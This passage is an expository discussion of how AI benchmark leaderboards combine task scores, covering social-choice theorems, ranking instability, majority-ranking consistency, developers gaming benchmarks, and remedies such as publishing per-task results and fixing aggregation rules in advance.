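Human-normalized scores can be negative, but averaging them avoids the theorem by assuming that their units are comparable, with the gap between random play and the human counting equally in every game. Roberts (2006) notes that economists have long compared people's welfare to avoid Arrow's theorem. On a leaderboard, the reference determines how tasks are compared, so changing it can change the ranking. Roberts also finds that even with full comparability, the possible rules are insensitive to some questions of distribution.

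### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable real leaderboards are, which can't be worked out from Arrow's theorem. Their diversity score is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. To measure the stability of leaderboards that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves all the models' scores on that task toward chance without changing their order. They then searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that would change the overall ranking most.

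| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, 8 language tasks | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE, 9 language tasks | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 tasks | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the largest move. Adding noise to a task reduces its weight in the average. Changing the reference also changes the weights in an arithmetic mean of ratios, so these figures indicate how much damage a badly chosen reference could do.

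The figures are worst cases, and some noise mixtures could leave as little as 1% of a task's answers intact. A milder test kept at least half the answers on every task, so no task's weight could fall by more than half. In that test, the worst mixture still reversed 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model by 45% of the list's length.

For leaderboards that use mean win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves, then searched for lower-ranked models whose addition would change that order most. On more than half of these leaderboards, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the top group. However, seven of these leaderboards list only 26 models each, so the top group has about five models and such a move is only two places. The correlations with diversity were also weaker, at 0.61 for reversed pairs and 0.50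 for the largest move.

Stability alone is a poor goal, since a benchmark that repeats one task a hundred times is perfectly stable. The more model rankings differ from task to task, the more the overall ranking depends on each task's weight, and organizers can't avoid choosing those weights by switching to a different average.

### When majority rankings are consistent

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only well-behaved ones. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in the rankings that guarantee a consistent result under pairwise majority. Their voters are metrics instead of tasks, so accuracy, running time and output length each rank the models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

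These rankings can form a cycle. On formal logic, the order is GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 for accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 for speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 for brevity. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. The researchers searched sets of three metrics drawn from six and found cycles in 51 subjects.

With an odd number of metrics, three or more, any one of these conditions rules out cycles:

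- Single-peaked: the models fit on a line so that each metric has one favorite and likes models less the farther they are from it in either direction.
- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric ranks one whole group above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- Distance-restricted: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

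On the subject of human aging, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 meet the first condition. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. The June version is second on both accuracy and speed, so it fits between the other two on the line, and it beats each of them on two of the three metrics.

The next table shows how often real results met at least one condition and how often pairwise majority worked anyway. PMLB and OpenML both compare conventional machine-learning methods. PMLB compares them on accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and OpenML on accuracy, training time and prediction time.

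| Benchmark | Cases | At least one condition met | Consistent ranking | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's MMLU results | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so organizers can check the majority ranking for cycles directly. Even if there is a cycle, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, *Beyond Arrow* recommends a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of the 19 OpenML datasets without an overall winner, 18 had a shortlist that left out at least one method.

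These results are encouraging for comparisons of a few models, but less so for long leaderboards. The MMLU cases used sets of only three to nine models. With three metrics, the share of single-peaked cases fell from 93% for sets of three to 23% for sets of nine. The choice of metrics matters too. Every majority ranking was consistent with three nearly identical measures of accuracy, as expected, while 81% were consistent with one measure of accuracy plus time and length.

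A consistent ranking can also depend on which questions are sampled. Resampling the MMLU questions left the whole order unchanged in about 76% of samples, and the winner still beat every other model in 87%.

### Developers change results, not votes

A rule that always gives a consistent ranking can still be open to manipulation. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings when at least three candidates could win. Unless a single voter always decides the outcome, any such rule sometimes lets a voter get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

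The theorem is about voters who misreport their preferences, so it doesn't directly apply to AI developers. If tasks are treated as the voters, developers are outsiders who change the votes, which is closer to bribery. The theorem makes an exception for dictatorship, but letting one task decide the ranking doesn't prevent this kind of gaming, because a developer then needs to train on only that task.

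*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* points out that the theorem also doesn't measure how difficult manipulation is. The theorem treats the mean win rate and pairwise majority as equally manipulable, but the median model on BIG-Bench Hard would need to train on nearly twice as many tasks to manipulate the mean win rate as to manipulate pairwise majority. Such estimates are more useful than the theorem to organizers worried about training on test data. The theorem would be more relevant if people with a favorite model submitted the rankings. Proper scoring rules address dishonest forecasts, which are a different problem.

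### How well the remedies work

Publishing every model's result on every task has the best record for keeping rankings honest. It exposed the matrix300 speed-up and the Intel compiler optimization. Per-task results also let outsiders recalculate a ranking with another rule. Neuhof and Benjamini find in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects, so an overall leader may be a poor choice for a particular subject. But publication helps only if someone examines the numbers, and it can't reveal how many private versions a developer tested before choosing one.

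Once these results are public, organizers can easily report rankings under several references and averages. Such comparisons revealed insecure leads on Accelerate Bench and poor reference models on Arena-Hard. Calculating win rates against a new reference model takes more work because the judge has to compare every answer again. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), an open-source software package, measures how diverse a benchmark's tasks are and how strongly irrelevant changes affect its ranking.

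Publishing several rankings lets developers advertise whichever one suits them, as hardware vendors did with the old SPEC scores. Organizers should therefore name one official ranking and present the others as checks. There is good evidence that comparing several rankings exposes misranking, but none yet that publishing them reduces gaming.

Fixing the reference and the rule before anyone submits results prevents organizers from choosing them to favor a particular model. It would also have prevented the swap on NeuCo-Bench, whose task weights depended on the submissions. Even stating the rule would be progress in some fields. Nematallah reports that most of the work presented at MICRO 2023, a computer architecture conference, did not specify which average it used. He recommends deciding what the benchmark should maximize before choosing a mean.

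A fixed rule doesn't stop gaming, though, and it lets developers work out which improvements will raise their score. A fixed reference also goes out of date, as AlpacaEval's first one did. SPEC fixes the rule and the reference machine for each edition, which is a reasonable compromise.

Smith's advice to combine raw results first and normalize afterwards has the strongest mathematical support, but it applies in the fewest cases. Dividing every model's total by the same reference total can't change the order, and when models forecast many independent questions, it also gives them little incentive to misreport their forecasts. But the raw results need a common unit and sensible weights, or one long task will still dominate the ranking.

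The divisor must also be the same for every competitor. Nematallah warns about studies of shared processors that divide each design's speed under a shared load by its speed when running one program alone. Suppose design A runs at speed 10 alone and 8 under load, and design B runs at 15 and 9. B is faster in both conditions, but A would rank first because its ratio is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. The ratio measures how much of its speed each design keeps under load.
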